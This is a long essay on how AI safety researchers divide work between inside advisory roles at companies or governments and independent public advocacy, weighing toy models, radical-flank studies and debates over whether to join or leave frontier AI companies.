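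Not everyone can speak out first and take an inside role later. A company may refuse to hire someone who has publicly attacked it, and governments can be just as wary. Primack and von Hippel found that official committees tended to exclude scientists who had taken strong public stands, on the grounds that they would not easily join a consensus. This biased the committees towards existing policy, because its supporters had rarely needed to take such stands. A researcher who hopes to advise such a government might reasonably publish her technical reasons for concern before she joins, but leave her harshest criticism of named officials until later.

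Some of these choices are much easier to undo than others. A researcher who leaves a company quietly and on good terms can often return, and she can still criticise it later. If she denounces it as she leaves, it probably won't rehire her, and its competitors may not hire her either. If she joins a company, she can resign quickly, but her confidentiality obligations may last for years, and people who distrust the company may go on distrusting her. If she publishes an opinion, others can always quote it, though she can say openly that she has changed her mind.

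A resignation can make people listen because the speaker gives up her job, but she can give up the same job only once. Coxon could keep repeating his warning, but he could not leave Anthropic again. An employee who resigns over a minor dispute therefore has less influence when a serious one arises. While she is still employed, she can also use the possibility of leaving to bargain with her managers, as long as they believe she would do it, but she loses that leverage once she resigns.

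Although this seems to favour waiting, her knowledge of the company loses value once she leaves. If METR's estimate is right, six months away from Anthropic now leaves a researcher about as far behind its models as a year away did before late 2025. OpenAI started training its next major model on 28 August, so someone who left the day before would have missed it. Within a year, she might be able to say little more about the company's newest systems than a careful reader of its publications could.

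Knowledge of how a company works can last longer than knowledge of particular models. A former employee may still understand who makes the decisions, how the company reviews new models and what managers do when a safety test delays a launch. An evaluator or a legislator can use that for years, unless the company reorganises. She should say early what she knows about particular models, if she is free to, and can take more time over what she knows about the institution. If she leaves without a public statement and plans to speak in two years, she may keep her reputation for discretion but have nothing current to tell.

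If she is still at the company, waiting can make sense when she expects to learn something definite, such as the result of a test next month. She would then know more when she spoke, and she could still resign. Waiting makes less sense if she is only hoping for a better moment. Primack and von Hippel thought people regularly overestimate their future influence because they can see how hard the present fight is but not how hard a future one will be.

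Short timelines also limit how often anyone can switch roles. The writer on outsiders notes that people need time to recognise that they should join a company, to leave their organisation and to settle into the new job. If those steps took nine months, a person who expected the crucial decisions within two years could fit in one change, perhaps two, but would spend much of the period learning new systems and handing over old work. The same writer expects the most useful work in the final months before AI systems take over safety research to happen inside the companies, where people can put safeguards into the models directly. Anyone who agrees and wants to take part would have to move well before it was obvious that they should.

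Colleagues can also keep each other at a non-profit, because each may do more good by staying as long as the others stay, even if all of them would do more good at a company. The writer suggests that companies could solve this by acquiring whole organisations. The staff would keep working together and gain the access they lacked. But if the organisation was an evaluator, the company would have bought one of the few outsiders able to check its claims.

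## The argument for a division of labour

A researcher who alternates between the two roles spends months of each change learning a new job, and may never regain the access or the neutrality she gave up. She could instead stay in one role and rely on other people to fill the other. Under a division of labour, some researchers specialise in insider influence and others in independent public speech. The argument that AI safety should work this way has five premises:

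1. Private advice and public pressure can both change decisions about AI.
2. Doing one makes the same person worse at the other.
3. People differ in which they do well.
4. The two kinds of work help each other, or at least do not cancel out.
5. The field can keep the number of people in each role near a sensible balance.

### A model with ten researchers

In a simple model, ten equally able researchers produce private influence, x, and public pressure, y. A full-time specialist adds one unit to either x or y. The field's total achievement is √(xy), so a lot of one can't make up for having almost none of the other.

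*Lobbying, inside and out* suggests a reason to multiply insider influence and public voice. Its mathematical model describes a politician who decides how far a reform should go while one interest group defends the status quo and another pushes for change. The groups use private lobbying to change what the proposal contains and public campaigning to affect whether it survives. If AI laws are made in roughly this way, a bill must both keep its substance and pass to achieve anything, so neither good drafting nor public support is enough alone.

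| Arrangement | Private influence (x) | Public pressure (y) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five specialists in each role | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ten people who split their time and lose half their effectiveness | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Nine insiders and one public voice | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Ten people who split their time at no cost | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Five specialists in each role do twice as well as ten people who lose half their effectiveness by mixing the roles. But if mixing the roles doesn't make people less effective, the ten do exactly as well as the specialists. So when everyone is equally able, the case for specialising depends entirely on the claim that doing one kind of work makes a person worse at the other.

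Specialists can also do badly if too many take the same role. Nine insiders and one public voice achieve only 3, and ten people who mixed the roles would do better if they kept more than 60% of their effectiveness. Adding an eleventh researcher to the specialists would raise their result by about 0.16 if the newcomer were an insider and about 1.24 if the newcomer were a public voice. The balance doesn't have to be exact, though. Seven people in one role and three in the other achieve about 4.6, only 8% less than an even split.

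If the field achieves x plus y instead, ten specialists achieve 10 however they divide themselves between the two roles. Mixing the roles at half effectiveness would still be a mistake, since it would achieve only 5.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Multiplying implies that ten insiders would achieve nothing if nobody spoke in public, yet Geoffrey Irving helped word the Seoul commitments without needing a protest. People outside the field also create public pressure. If opponents of data centres and other critics of the industry already supply three units of that pressure, the ten researchers do best with six or seven insiders, achieving about 6.5, compared with about 5.5 if all ten were insiders. This assumes that the other critics want something that would also make a catastrophe less likely, which might not be true of a campaign about water bills.

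### Whether either kind of work changes decisions

A sceptic could reject the argument at the start, because AI companies respond to investors, rivals and accidents, and there is little sign that CeSIA's additions to official documents or ControlAI's signatures have stopped a company from training a model.

The premise doesn't require that much, because decisions about AI also include laws, and public opinion has influenced at least one important vote. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* describes how ninety-nine US senators voted to strike a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht gives much of the credit to popular opposition, voiced by the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. The moratorium could have blocked laws like California's SB 53.

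There is less evidence that private advice has an effect, because fewer people see the advice, but advisers have written parts of documents that governments and companies then adopted. If both kinds of work had almost no effect, how the field divided its effort between them would hardly matter, and most of the ten researchers should do technical work instead.

### What it costs to do both

Many people combine insider work with public advocacy. Richard Garwin did both for years, and ControlAI's staff brief lawmakers in private while campaigning in public. Organisations that lobby international bodies also commonly do both. If people can combine the two easily, the field gains very little from having them specialise.

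ControlAI can easily combine private briefings with public writing because it says the same thing in both and doesn't depend on the lawmakers it briefs. This is much harder for someone who works for the institution she would criticise, or who advises it and wants to keep its trust. She knows things she isn't allowed to repeat, and her audience has reasons to doubt her reassurances. The field therefore needs some people who are independent of the companies and officials they criticise. Those people can still hold as many private meetings as they like, so the field doesn't need one group for meetings and another for newspaper articles.

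A second disadvantage affects even people who are completely independent, because someone who does a job for a few hours a week gets less practice at it. The head of an American advocacy group argued that ten researchers who each spend a tenth of their time on advocacy probably achieve no more than one full-time advocate. The full-time advocate repeats her pitch until she can tell from politicians' faces which version works. Her group can also afford an office near Congress and a service that tracks what legislators are doing. A part-time advocate flies in for a few days and takes whatever meetings she can get. The head of the group wanted funders to pay for more full-time advocates, but the point about practice seems sound.

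Nobody has measured either loss, so the model's figure of one half is only an illustration. The true loss could easily be larger for an employee of a frontier company who wants to criticise their employer, and it might be close to zero for a professor who occasionally briefs a minister.

### Differences in talent and circumstances

In the model, everybody was also equally good at both jobs. Suppose instead that five of the ten can each produce 1.5 units a year of private influence or 0.5 of public pressure, and that the other five have the reverse abilities. If they all specialise in their stronger job, they produce 7.5 units of each. If they all split their time equally, they produce 5 units of each, even if mixing the jobs doesn't reduce anyone's output. Differences in ability are therefore a separate reason to specialise.

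If all ten chose the wrong role, they would achieve only 2.5. This is a real risk because people easily mistake what they find comfortable for what they do well. A researcher who would be embarrassed to hold a placard may persuade herself that she is better suited to a quiet, well-paid job. Some of the skills are also easier to learn than they look. When Charbel-Raphael started in policy, he recited talking points at officials, but he taught himself to listen.

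Circumstances are harder to change than skills. A junior employee on a work visa risks far more by speaking out than Hubinger did, and training would not give her his standing. Someone who has already denounced the AI companies loses little by continuing to campaign, since they probably won't hire her.

A researcher who isn't sure which role suits her can find out with fairly little effort. She could give a few interviews, brief a few officials, and ask somebody who was present which she did better. Her own impression is less reliable, particularly if one job pays several times as much as the other.

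### Radical groups and their moderate neighbours

Campaigners might help advisers just by making them look reasonable, or they might make everybody who worries about AI look like a crank. Sociologists call either result a radical flank effect, a change in support for a movement's moderates caused by the presence of its radicals.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the idea in two experiments. In the first, 1,116 people read about two animal rights groups. Everyone read the same description of a moderate group that held peaceful demonstrations against cruelty, but the description of the other group varied. It wanted either better farm conditions or a complete end to eating animals, and its members either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and in some cases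 advocated violence. The second experiment, with 1,656 participants, used climate groups. The radical aim was to end all fossil fuel use within a year, and the radical tactics included damaging companies' property and throwing stones at their employees' cars.

Radical tactics by the other group slightly increased support for the moderate group. Average support for the moderates was 5.25 on a seven-point scale when the other group used radical tactics and 5.01 when it did not. In the climate experiment, the averages were 73 and 69 out of 100. Both differences were about 0.14 standard deviations. When the other group was radical, the moderates' methods seemed milder by comparison, and participants identified more with the moderates. Radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them.

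Radical aims had no reliable effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. This matters for AI because MIRI and PauseAI have radical aims but pursue them through books, briefings and lawful protests. The experiments give little reason to think that a call to halt frontier development will make compulsory incident reporting more popular. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics helped the moderates mainly when the radical group had a moderate aim, and made hardly any difference when it had a radical one, though this pattern could be due to chance. A slightly better rating for the moderates would not justify violence such as smashing up data centres.

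Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have favoured a positive result. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which made a contrast easy to notice. Nobody tried to convince them that the groups were the same, as an opponent of AI regulation might.

In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues looked for the effect in a real protest campaign. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. The polling company YouGov surveyed people shortly before the protests, and 1,415 of them answered again afterwards. Those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to have become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Across the whole sample, support for Friends of the Earth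 rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

A survey can't establish the cause as firmly as an experiment. COP27, a United Nations climate conference, took place at the same time and might have raised interest in every climate group. Social Change Lab, which organised the survey, argued in an earlier report that the conference did not explain the link, because people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil did not become more supportive of climate policies. If anything, their support fell slightly, though this could have been chance. There were also weak signs of polarisation. Awareness of the protesters was associated with lower support for climate policies among people who already felt distant from Friends of the Earth, and with higher support among people who felt close to it. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a law, because a friendlier view of a moderate organisation is useful mainly if it leads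 to support for its proposals.

A larger experiment found that extreme protests did not make a more moderate climate group any more popular. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports how a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens responded to a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The extreme actions reduced support for the activists and for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the most extreme actions reduced it most.

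Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes a result between these two. Nylund and colleagues asked 178 Australian psychology students and 511 British adults about protests with moderate or extreme tactics. Extreme tactics could turn people against the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that such tactics reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action.

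The field should not plan around a benefit this small and inconsistent. The results better support the weaker claim that radicals don't harm moderates, since the radicals mostly damaged their own reputations. But the French experiment did find damage to the policies themselves. All this research also concerns causes that the public knows well. Many people can tell Friends of the Earth apart from protesters on a motorway, but few could say how METR differs from PauseAI.

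### When officials already agree

Campaigners can also help advisers by making it politically safe for officials to take advice they already accept. PauseAI describes a member of the European Parliament who told its staff that she agreed with them but could not act without public support. She may only have wanted to end the conversation politely. But American officials also tend to avoid leading on an issue, even one they sympathise with, until prominent colleagues and well-resourced groups share their position.

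*Lobbying strategies and success* (De Bruycker and Beyers, 2018) compared private lobbying with public campaigning on 78 proposed European Union laws, using media coverage and more than 200 interviews with people who had worked on the proposals. Neither approach was inherently more successful. The effect of each depended partly on the group's other tactics and on the kind of issue. Public campaigning led to success when the group's position was popular in the media debate and when the group worked in a coalition.

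The finding about coalitions fits a division of labour, because coalition members can do different jobs. The finding about popularity is a warning to anyone planning to campaign for a demand that most people find strange. It may also overstate the effect of campaigning, since groups with a popular cause have more reason to go public and might have won anyway.

### Opening and closing doors in AI policy

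CeSIA has used public opinion to help its private work. It commissioned a poll in which French people supported red lines for AI by about nine to one, across party lines. A CeSIA adviser can show the result to a minister's staff as evidence that the minister could support a red line without political risk. Coverage of AI risk in the English-language press also helped CeSIA get some of its meetings.

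Public pressure could also help evaluators such as METR by making it harder for companies to refuse them access. Animal welfare groups have used a similar effect for years. One organisation may attack a meat company on social media while another praises it for investing in meat alternatives. The attacks give the company more reason to cooperate with the organisation that praises it.

Leicht thinks an organised AI safety movement would mostly reduce the field's access to policymakers. Few people outside the field can tell its organisations apart, and opponents of regulation would blame all of them for the protesters' worst actions. Moderates benefit from radicals only if the public sees the two as clearly separate, which is hard when the same donors fund both. Trump administration officials were already watching who funded AI safety groups and dismissing advice they could trace to the main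 donors.

A frightening incident could make this much worse. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported that OpenAI's San Francisco offices went into lockdown over a threat purportedly made by an activist. The activist was said to be a senior member of Stop AI, which campaigns against superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI both publicly condemned violence, but an official who had never heard of either group might remember only that someone worried about AI had threatened people.

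Leicht also fears that organising a movement would spoil the public support that already exists. The opposition to the moratorium on state laws impressed senators because it seemed spontaneous. If donors had paid to organise it, supporters of the moratorium could have called it fake, and officials might have discounted the views of people who were angry of their own accord.

Leicht made these predictions before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. ControlAI has since gained the support of many more British lawmakers. When Collin Burns lost his government post, the White House was reportedly worried about his connection with a frontier company, not with a campaign group. Still, ministers rarely explain why they have stopped talking to an adviser, so the damage could be larger than outsiders can see.

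Another objection is that campaigns can't keep up with the technology. Leicht points out that a movement for a pause at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model, would now be demanding something unworkable. Movements find it hard to change their demands because supporters see this as betrayal. Campaigners reply that their job is to show what the public wants a law to achieve, and that specialists can write the details. This division of work is attractive, but a politician could respond to a vague demand for AI regulation with a law that does nothing about catastrophe. Advisers would have to take part in the discussions to point out what was missing, and campaigners would have to be willing to tell their supporters that the law wasn't enough.

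Leicht would prefer narrow organisations that represent a specific group, such as artists concerned about copyright. Encode, a youth advocacy group, made progress by working on a law against sexual images of children. Groups like these would be harder to discredit as fronts for AI safety. They would also have less reason to mention extinction, an omission Gabriel Alfour complains about.

Advisers can harm campaigners too. A government that wants to avoid binding rules can cite the voluntary reporting framework that advisers helped it write as evidence that it has already acted. A company can answer a campaigner by introducing its own worried scientists. Many people also find it odd that someone who thinks AI might kill everyone would help to build it, and some conclude that the danger can't be serious or that the warnings are a trick to keep out competitors. An adviser can limit the damage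 by saying, whenever she recommends a modest measure, that it would not be enough, though the official she is trying to help will sometimes not want to hear this.

The model gives a rough idea of how much such harm matters. If each campaigner reduces every insider's influence by 10%, an even split achieves about 3.5 instead of 5. The best arrangement is then seven insiders and three campaigners, which achieves about 3.8. When results depend on having both kinds of work, even fairly serious damage is a reason to have fewer campaigners, not to have none. But if private influence and public pressure add up, the same damage makes it best to put all ten people in one role, and either role works equally well. Leicht and the campaigners may disagree more about how much advisers can achieve without protests than about how much harm protests do.

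### Where people work

Good figures on the current balance between researchers and advocates are scarce. The advocate who stressed the value of practice used LinkedIn and organisations' websites to count people working on AI governance in the United States, and found the equivalent of about 203 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. The count left out technical researchers, government employees and the advocate's own group. Most of the large AI safety donors had declined to fund that group, and it expected its staff to have to leave the field. The list behind the count is not public.

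Even if these numbers are right, they don't show how many people work as insiders and how many speak in public. Most of the researchers probably do neither, and the advocates include both people who lobby privately and people who talk to the press. The count does suggest that the field puts far more effort into working out what governments should do than into telling policymakers or the public about it.

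There is a clearer difference in money between public campaigning and technical safety research. The campaign group PauseAI says it has raised $600,000 since it started in 2023, and has used it to build a presence in more than 15 countries. According to a memo for a meeting of leaders in effective altruism, a movement with close ties to AI safety, starting pay for technical safety research at some employers is on the order of $1 million a year, including shares. One new employee could therefore earn more in a year than PauseAI had raised in its history. According to the same memo, public campaigners are paid much less and attract a lot more hatred.

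With incentives like these, the field could drift far from balance without anyone intending it. Carlsmith discussed this danger when he joined Anthropic, which critics say already employs too many of the people who worry most about AI. He agreed that this concentration could encourage groupthink, make people less willing to criticise the company, keep some of them from more useful work elsewhere, and leave the field badly exposed if the company went wrong. He also saw a benefit in having many colleagues working on the same problems. He concluded that the job suited him much better than the alternatives, and wrote that he was "mostly just biting the bullet" on making the concentration worse.

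His reasoning may well have been right for him. But a hundred people could each reason this way, and each be nearly right, while the field became lopsided. Each new insider adds a little less than the one before, though salaries don't fall to match.

Donors could correct for this, but they have biases of their own. Charbel-Raphael thinks they neglect private advice because they can't see it, while campaigners complain that donors neglect them in favour of research. Both could be right, because donors can see a published paper but not a private memo, and a paper is respectable while a protest isn't. Podcasts and conferences in the field also mostly feature researchers. Charbel-Raphael gives the example of a good newsletter on global risks that has too few readers. He thinks someone who increased its readership tenfold would do a great deal of good but would never be invited to discuss it on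 the field's best-known podcast.

The best reply is that the field needs only a rough balance. In the model, any split between seven to three and three to seven loses less than a tenth of the result. A handful of donors supply much of the money, so they could noticeably change the balance by paying campaigners better or guaranteeing an income to employees who resign to speak out. They could also fund an annual count of where people work, so that a graduate choosing between two jobs would know which role was short of people.

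More money may soon be available, since the memo forecasts billions of dollars in new donations from people who have grown rich on AI shares. But if much of it comes from employees of frontier companies, it will be an awkward source of funding for independent criticism of those companies.

### What the argument leaves open

Someone could accept all five premises and still have no reason to take a particular job. The model counts every insider as one unit of private influence, but an adviser who is ignored has none. Her contribution could even be negative if her work mainly helps a company build dangerous systems faster or makes it look safer than it is. The argument supports having some people work where decisions are made, but it doesn't establish whether Anthropic, the British government or any other organisation is a good place to work. A researcher who believes that frontier companies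 do more harm than good could apply it only to governments.

The argument for a division of labour also does not support the field's current balance. "We need people in both roles" is true whether ten people are split five and five or nine and one, so it is a poor reply to someone who says that too many researchers work for AI companies or that there are too many campaigners.

People can easily use the argument as an excuse. An insider who keeps quiet may tell herself that campaigners will raise the alarm, while a campaigner who hasn't read the bill she is criticising may assume that advisers will fix the details. Each should ask whether anybody is doing the work she has left to others. An insider who learns that nine of her ten colleagues have made the same choice ought to be more willing to change her mind.

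### Norms between the two groups

The division of labour depends above all on people being honest about their roles. A public voice should disclose who pays her, including any donor who also funds the advisers she praises. An insider should say who employs her and whether her employer can stop her from discussing a subject. Otherwise listeners will take her silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

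Insiders should also explain how far they agree with the institution they have joined. Carlsmith worried that people would read his move as a general endorsement of Anthropic, and he published his reasons partly to prevent that. He wrote that he felt better about Anthropic's attitude to safety than some of its competitors', but disagreed with parts of its record and might have pushed harder for regulation. He would not feel obliged to defend the company or to object publicly each time it did something he disliked. Readers who know this have less reason to take his silence as approval.

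Neither group should attack the other in public to gain access. An adviser might win an official's confidence by describing campaigners as hysterical. Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates may gain support by drawing attention to radicals whose tactics differ from theirs, and Leicht urges donors to keep a clear distance from movement-building. But a tactic that helps one adviser can hurt everyone else. If the adviser's remarks increase private influence by 10% and reduce public pressure by 20%, the model's result falls by about 6%.

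An adviser doesn't have to pretend to agree with the campaigners. If she thinks a global halt would be a mistake, she should say so when an official asks, and give her reasons. But she shouldn't say it to make the official like her, or mock a fear that she shares. A good test is whether she would use the same words with the campaigners in the room.

Campaigners have matching obligations. They can criticise a company's conduct as harshly as the facts allow, and they can argue that people should not work there. They shouldn't accuse a particular employee of not caring whether people die just to get attention, or publish what she told them in confidence. If they do, insiders, who are best able to correct campaigners' factual errors, will stop talking to them.

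The two groups also need to avoid staging their disagreement. An adviser and a campaigner could secretly agree that one would make an extreme demand so that the other's looked moderate. Officials who discovered this would have good reason to distrust both, and the discovery would confirm what Leicht says opponents already suspect. Campaigners should ask for what they actually want, and advisers should recommend what they think would help. They can talk, share what they know and disclose that they do so, but each has to remain free to tell an official that the other is wrong.

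## The argument for staying out or leaving

A division of labour needs some insiders, but they could all work for governments. Some critics think that safety researchers should refuse to work for frontier AI companies and that those already there should leave. Yoshua Bengio, whose research on deep learning helped make today's AI systems possible, took this view in an open letter on 8 October 2026, addressed to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work".

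Bengio argued that the companies' safety efforts aren't slowing a dangerous race enough, because those efforts sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He doubted that governments would regulate in time. He also rejected the usual excuse for racing, that China or a less responsible company would otherwise win, because he thinks none of them is ready to build such systems safely.

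He admitted that he once made excuses for his own research, telling himself that the catastrophic risks were remote and that other people would fix them in time. He sees a similar fatalism in the companies, and quoted Jacob Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and thought the best they could do was keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as possible.

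Bengio said he wasn't judging those who stay, and that access to information and resources was a real reason to stay. But he also wrote that people who truly prioritise safety should leave. These positions are hard to reconcile, since someone might stay because that access lets her make a model safer.

Yoshua Bengio has an interest in persuading people to leave. He founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he wrote that it and similar groups lack time "and people like you". When LawZero launched, Fortune (2025) reported that it had raised $30 million from donors. By the time of the letter, Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million. Staff may well be scarcer than money now, but a founder who was hiring would probably say so even if it weren't true. An employee could check by asking how many good applicants LawZero turns down.

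She could also agree with Bengio about leaving and still doubt LawZero. Critics of its technical plan think frontier AI advances so fast, and costs so much to match, that LawZero's systems may arrive too late to matter.

His broader claim about independent work has support from a researcher who was about to join a frontier company's safety team. In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, the researcher observes that most promising approaches to AI safety began outside such companies, which adopted them later. One example is AI control, a set of methods for preventing an AI system from doing damage even if it is trying to, which Redwood Research pioneered.

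### What people who stayed have said

No employee who stayed seems to have publicly answered Bengio's letter directly, but some had already given their reasons for staying. A month earlier, Evan Hubinger had said that Anthropic was trying its best. This only partly answers Bengio, because his complaint was about the race and the companies' incentives, which can affect sincere people too.

Joe Benton's former colleagues had a better reason to stay, the fear that less conscientious people would replace them. In November 2025, as he moved to Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith wrote the fullest defence of joining a frontier company.

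Staff can sometimes change a company's conduct without leaving. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a page of career advice for OpenAI employees, reports that current staff raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. This was a success, but it did not concern how fast OpenAI trains its models. The page also warns employees that their influence may disappear soon, and gives examples of people who left, such as Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute.

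### An earlier dispute over the same advice

Remmelt Ellen had made a harsher argument in early 2024. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* (Ellen, 2024) gave four reasons to expect that a safety researcher at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic would do harm. The first was that safety researchers couldn't catch up while other engineers kept making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world.

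The second was that safety research can improve the product. A method for making a model follow instructions also makes the model easier to sell, and a demonstration of a dangerous ability can give another researcher the idea of building it. Ellen also thought competition would change the job, since researchers have to comply or lose their posts if managers move them to commercial work. Finally, he argued that looking serious about safety helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers.

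Ellen's point about products goes further than Bengio's, but how strong it is depends on what the company would have done without the research. For example, a safety team might build a better monitor for dangerous behaviour. The monitor makes the release safer if the company would have released the model anyway. But if the company would otherwise have waited, the monitor may bring the release forward, in which case the team has sped up the race.

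Ellen wanted people to withdraw together. He asked the career advice group 80,000 Hours to stop recommending jobs at these companies. He thought this would make a whole community aware that the companies had not kept their side of the bargain, and he would rather see the companies hire "less talented sketchy-looking people". He had also complained that some of the advertised jobs had little to do with safety, and 80,000 Hours had removed one of them.

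Benjamin, a staff member, replied that 80,000 Hours disagreed and thought working at one of these companies could be the best step for some of its readers, even in a role unrelated to safety. A commenter added that if a worried researcher turned down a job, someone less skilled and less concerned about safety would take it. The company would still get its good publicity, and its staff would care a little less about the danger. The commenter also thought managers would find a worried engineer harder to dismiss than a worried safety specialist. Coxon, whose warning drew so much attention in 2026, did work on pretraining.

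In its first article on working at a leading AI lab, in June 2023, 80,000 Hours called it an important career option, though one with a risk of substantial harm in some cases. Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, explained that events over the following year had made the organisation more concerned about such jobs. Its overall view was that "it's complicated".

80,000 Hours still holds this view. The current version of its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* says that a frontier company is the best place for some readers, but that some roles there might be extremely harmful. It tells readers to examine both the role and the company, and to be willing to leave if they conclude the work is harmful. This leaves each person to decide alone, which Ellen thought was the wrong approach.

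Ellen and Bengio combine several claims that need different answers. One is that a company does more harm than good, so nobody should work there. Another is that safety staff lend the company trust it hasn't earned. Some people also hold that taking part is wrong whatever the consequences.

### Does Anthropic do more harm than good?

The former Anthropic team lead Shaya Zarkesh believes the company's overall effect is hard to justify. He argues that it has sped up the race by advancing the frontier and by pressuring OpenAI and Google. He thinks it has also helped China through distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. And he believes its distrust of China and its competitors has made cooperation harder.

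He describes a gradual change in Anthropic's strategy. The company was at first unsure whether to do research on making models more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually decided that pushing towards AI that improves itself was desirable. He was disturbed by how strong a reason it seemed to need before it would risk falling behind. But he gives it credit for delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

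Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, and he feels worse about the situation when he imagines the industry without it. He warns that this exercise also requires imagining what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He calls his conclusion a first-pass view and is less sure of it than he would like to be. It predates METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which adds to one of the harms he lists, the acceleration of AI development.

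The disagreement depends largely on how Anthropic's rivals would behave without it. If OpenAI and Google would move just as fast, Anthropic adds little to the race and any good it does comes with little added harm, but if each new Claude model makes them hurry, Anthropic is also responsible for some of the risk they create. Holden Karnofsky expects the rivals to race regardless, while Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has changed their behaviour, but nobody has measured its effect on them.

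The case for staying out or leaving also depends on how difficult the safety problem is. Mowshowitz points out that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough. Having a careful company in the lead matters a lot if careful work is enough to solve the problem, but if the problem is much harder than that, even the careful company's work may end in catastrophe.

Carlsmith's case for Anthropic rests on actions that frontier companies are uniquely or unusually well placed to take. He lists setting good industry practices, studying frightening behaviour in new models, supporting regulation and pauses, and raising the alarm at the right time. Many of these would help governments restrain AI development, so he doesn't accept that people who want restraint must work outside the companies.

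However, outsiders can do several of the things on his list. METR studies frontier models, and ControlAI campaigns for regulation. Only a company can delay its own training runs or turn its computing power over to safety research, and such actions tend to be expensive. Carlsmith is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic taking steps that would seriously damage its business. The delayed training run that Zarkesh mentions therefore supports Carlsmith's case better than another published paper would.

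Anthropic's record of raising the alarm is mixed. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) isn't sure whether it can be moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you think you would do it more safely than your competitors, but he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances. He complains that when Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject. Soon afterwards, though, Amodei addressed the UN Security Council, and Bengio, who also spoke there, described their speeches as very similar.

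### Leaving alone and leaving together

Carlsmith doesn't think the question about Anthropic settles whether he should work there. He knows people who he believes do good at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful. He accepts that a new employee should start by assuming she will strengthen whatever her employer is already doing. But her own work may do enough in the opposite direction to outweigh that.

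An invented example shows how this could be true. Suppose an employee does 10 units of good a year through her safety work and 12 units of harm by helping the company compete. If she left, her replacement would do half as much good and 90% as much harm.

| What happens | Good | Harm | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| She leaves and the company replaces her | 5 | 10.8 | −5.8 |
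| She leaves and nobody replaces her | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an employee's job does 10 units of good and 12 of harm. If she alone leaves, the company can replace her, so the world loses 5 units of good and avoids only 1.2 of harm. She should stay, even though her job does more harm than good. But if so many people leave that the company can't replace them, each departure loses 10 units of good and avoids 12 of harm. Each employee could therefore be right to stay given what the others are doing, but it would be better if they all left together.

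Leaving can do good even if the company replaces some of the people who leave. If 100 people like her left, the world would be better off as long as the company filled no more than 34 of their posts, but worse off if it filled 40.

The quality of the replacement matters too. According to *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, far more people want to join frontier safety teams than the companies can hire, so the next applicant may be almost as good. If the employee's replacement did 90% of the good and 90% of the harm, leaving would by itself lose 1 unit of good and avoid 1.2 units of harm. The commenter who answered Ellen assumed that replacements would be noticeably worse, which is more likely for someone as senior as Hubinger than for a recent graduate.

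The answer can also depend on what she would do next. In the original example, her leaving makes things worse by 3.8 units before counting what she does next, so she should go if she could do more than 3.8 units of good elsewhere that nobody else would do. Bengio's claim about a shortage of people matters most here, because all her work at LawZero is extra if the post would otherwise stay empty, but she adds little if she only displaces an equally good applicant.

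Her present role also matters. An engineer who trains models might do 2 units of good and 12 of harm. If the same kind of replacement took over, the engineer's departure by itself would lose 1 unit of good and avoid 1.2 of harm, so the engineer should leave without waiting for anyone else.

This is a problem for an appeal to people who prioritise safety, because those who answer it may be people whose work does more good than harm. Suppose a company's safety researchers each do 10 units of good and 3 of harm. If they all left and the company didn't replace them, each departure would lose 10 units of good to avoid 3 of harm. A joint departure helps most if it includes the engineers who make the models more capable, but they may be the least likely to sympathise with Bengio's letter. Many safety-focused employees, some of them very senior, left OpenAI in spring 2024 after losing confidence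 in its leadership, and the company went on training new models.

Rivals could also take over the work. Even if nobody replaced the original employee and her colleagues, leaving one company would avoid 12 units of harm each only if other companies did no more work as a result. Customers and investors would probably move to those companies. Once a sixth of the harm had moved with them, leaving would no longer have an advantage.

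Leaving together therefore works much better if people leave several companies at once, or if governments restrain the rest. Carlsmith makes a similar point about whole companies. He compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by going ahead. A company that holds back doesn't achieve much if some of the others intend to go ahead regardless.

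Employees can apply collective pressure without resigning. In 2023 OpenAI's staff got their chief executive back by threatening to leave, but they had one simple demand and an offer of jobs at Microsoft. Fortune (2026) reported that the concern behind the July 2026 letter also helped persuade OpenAI and Anthropic to take steps to pause training. Still, signing a letter is much easier than resigning, so the number of signatures indicates how many people are worried but not how many would leave.

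### Lending a company trust

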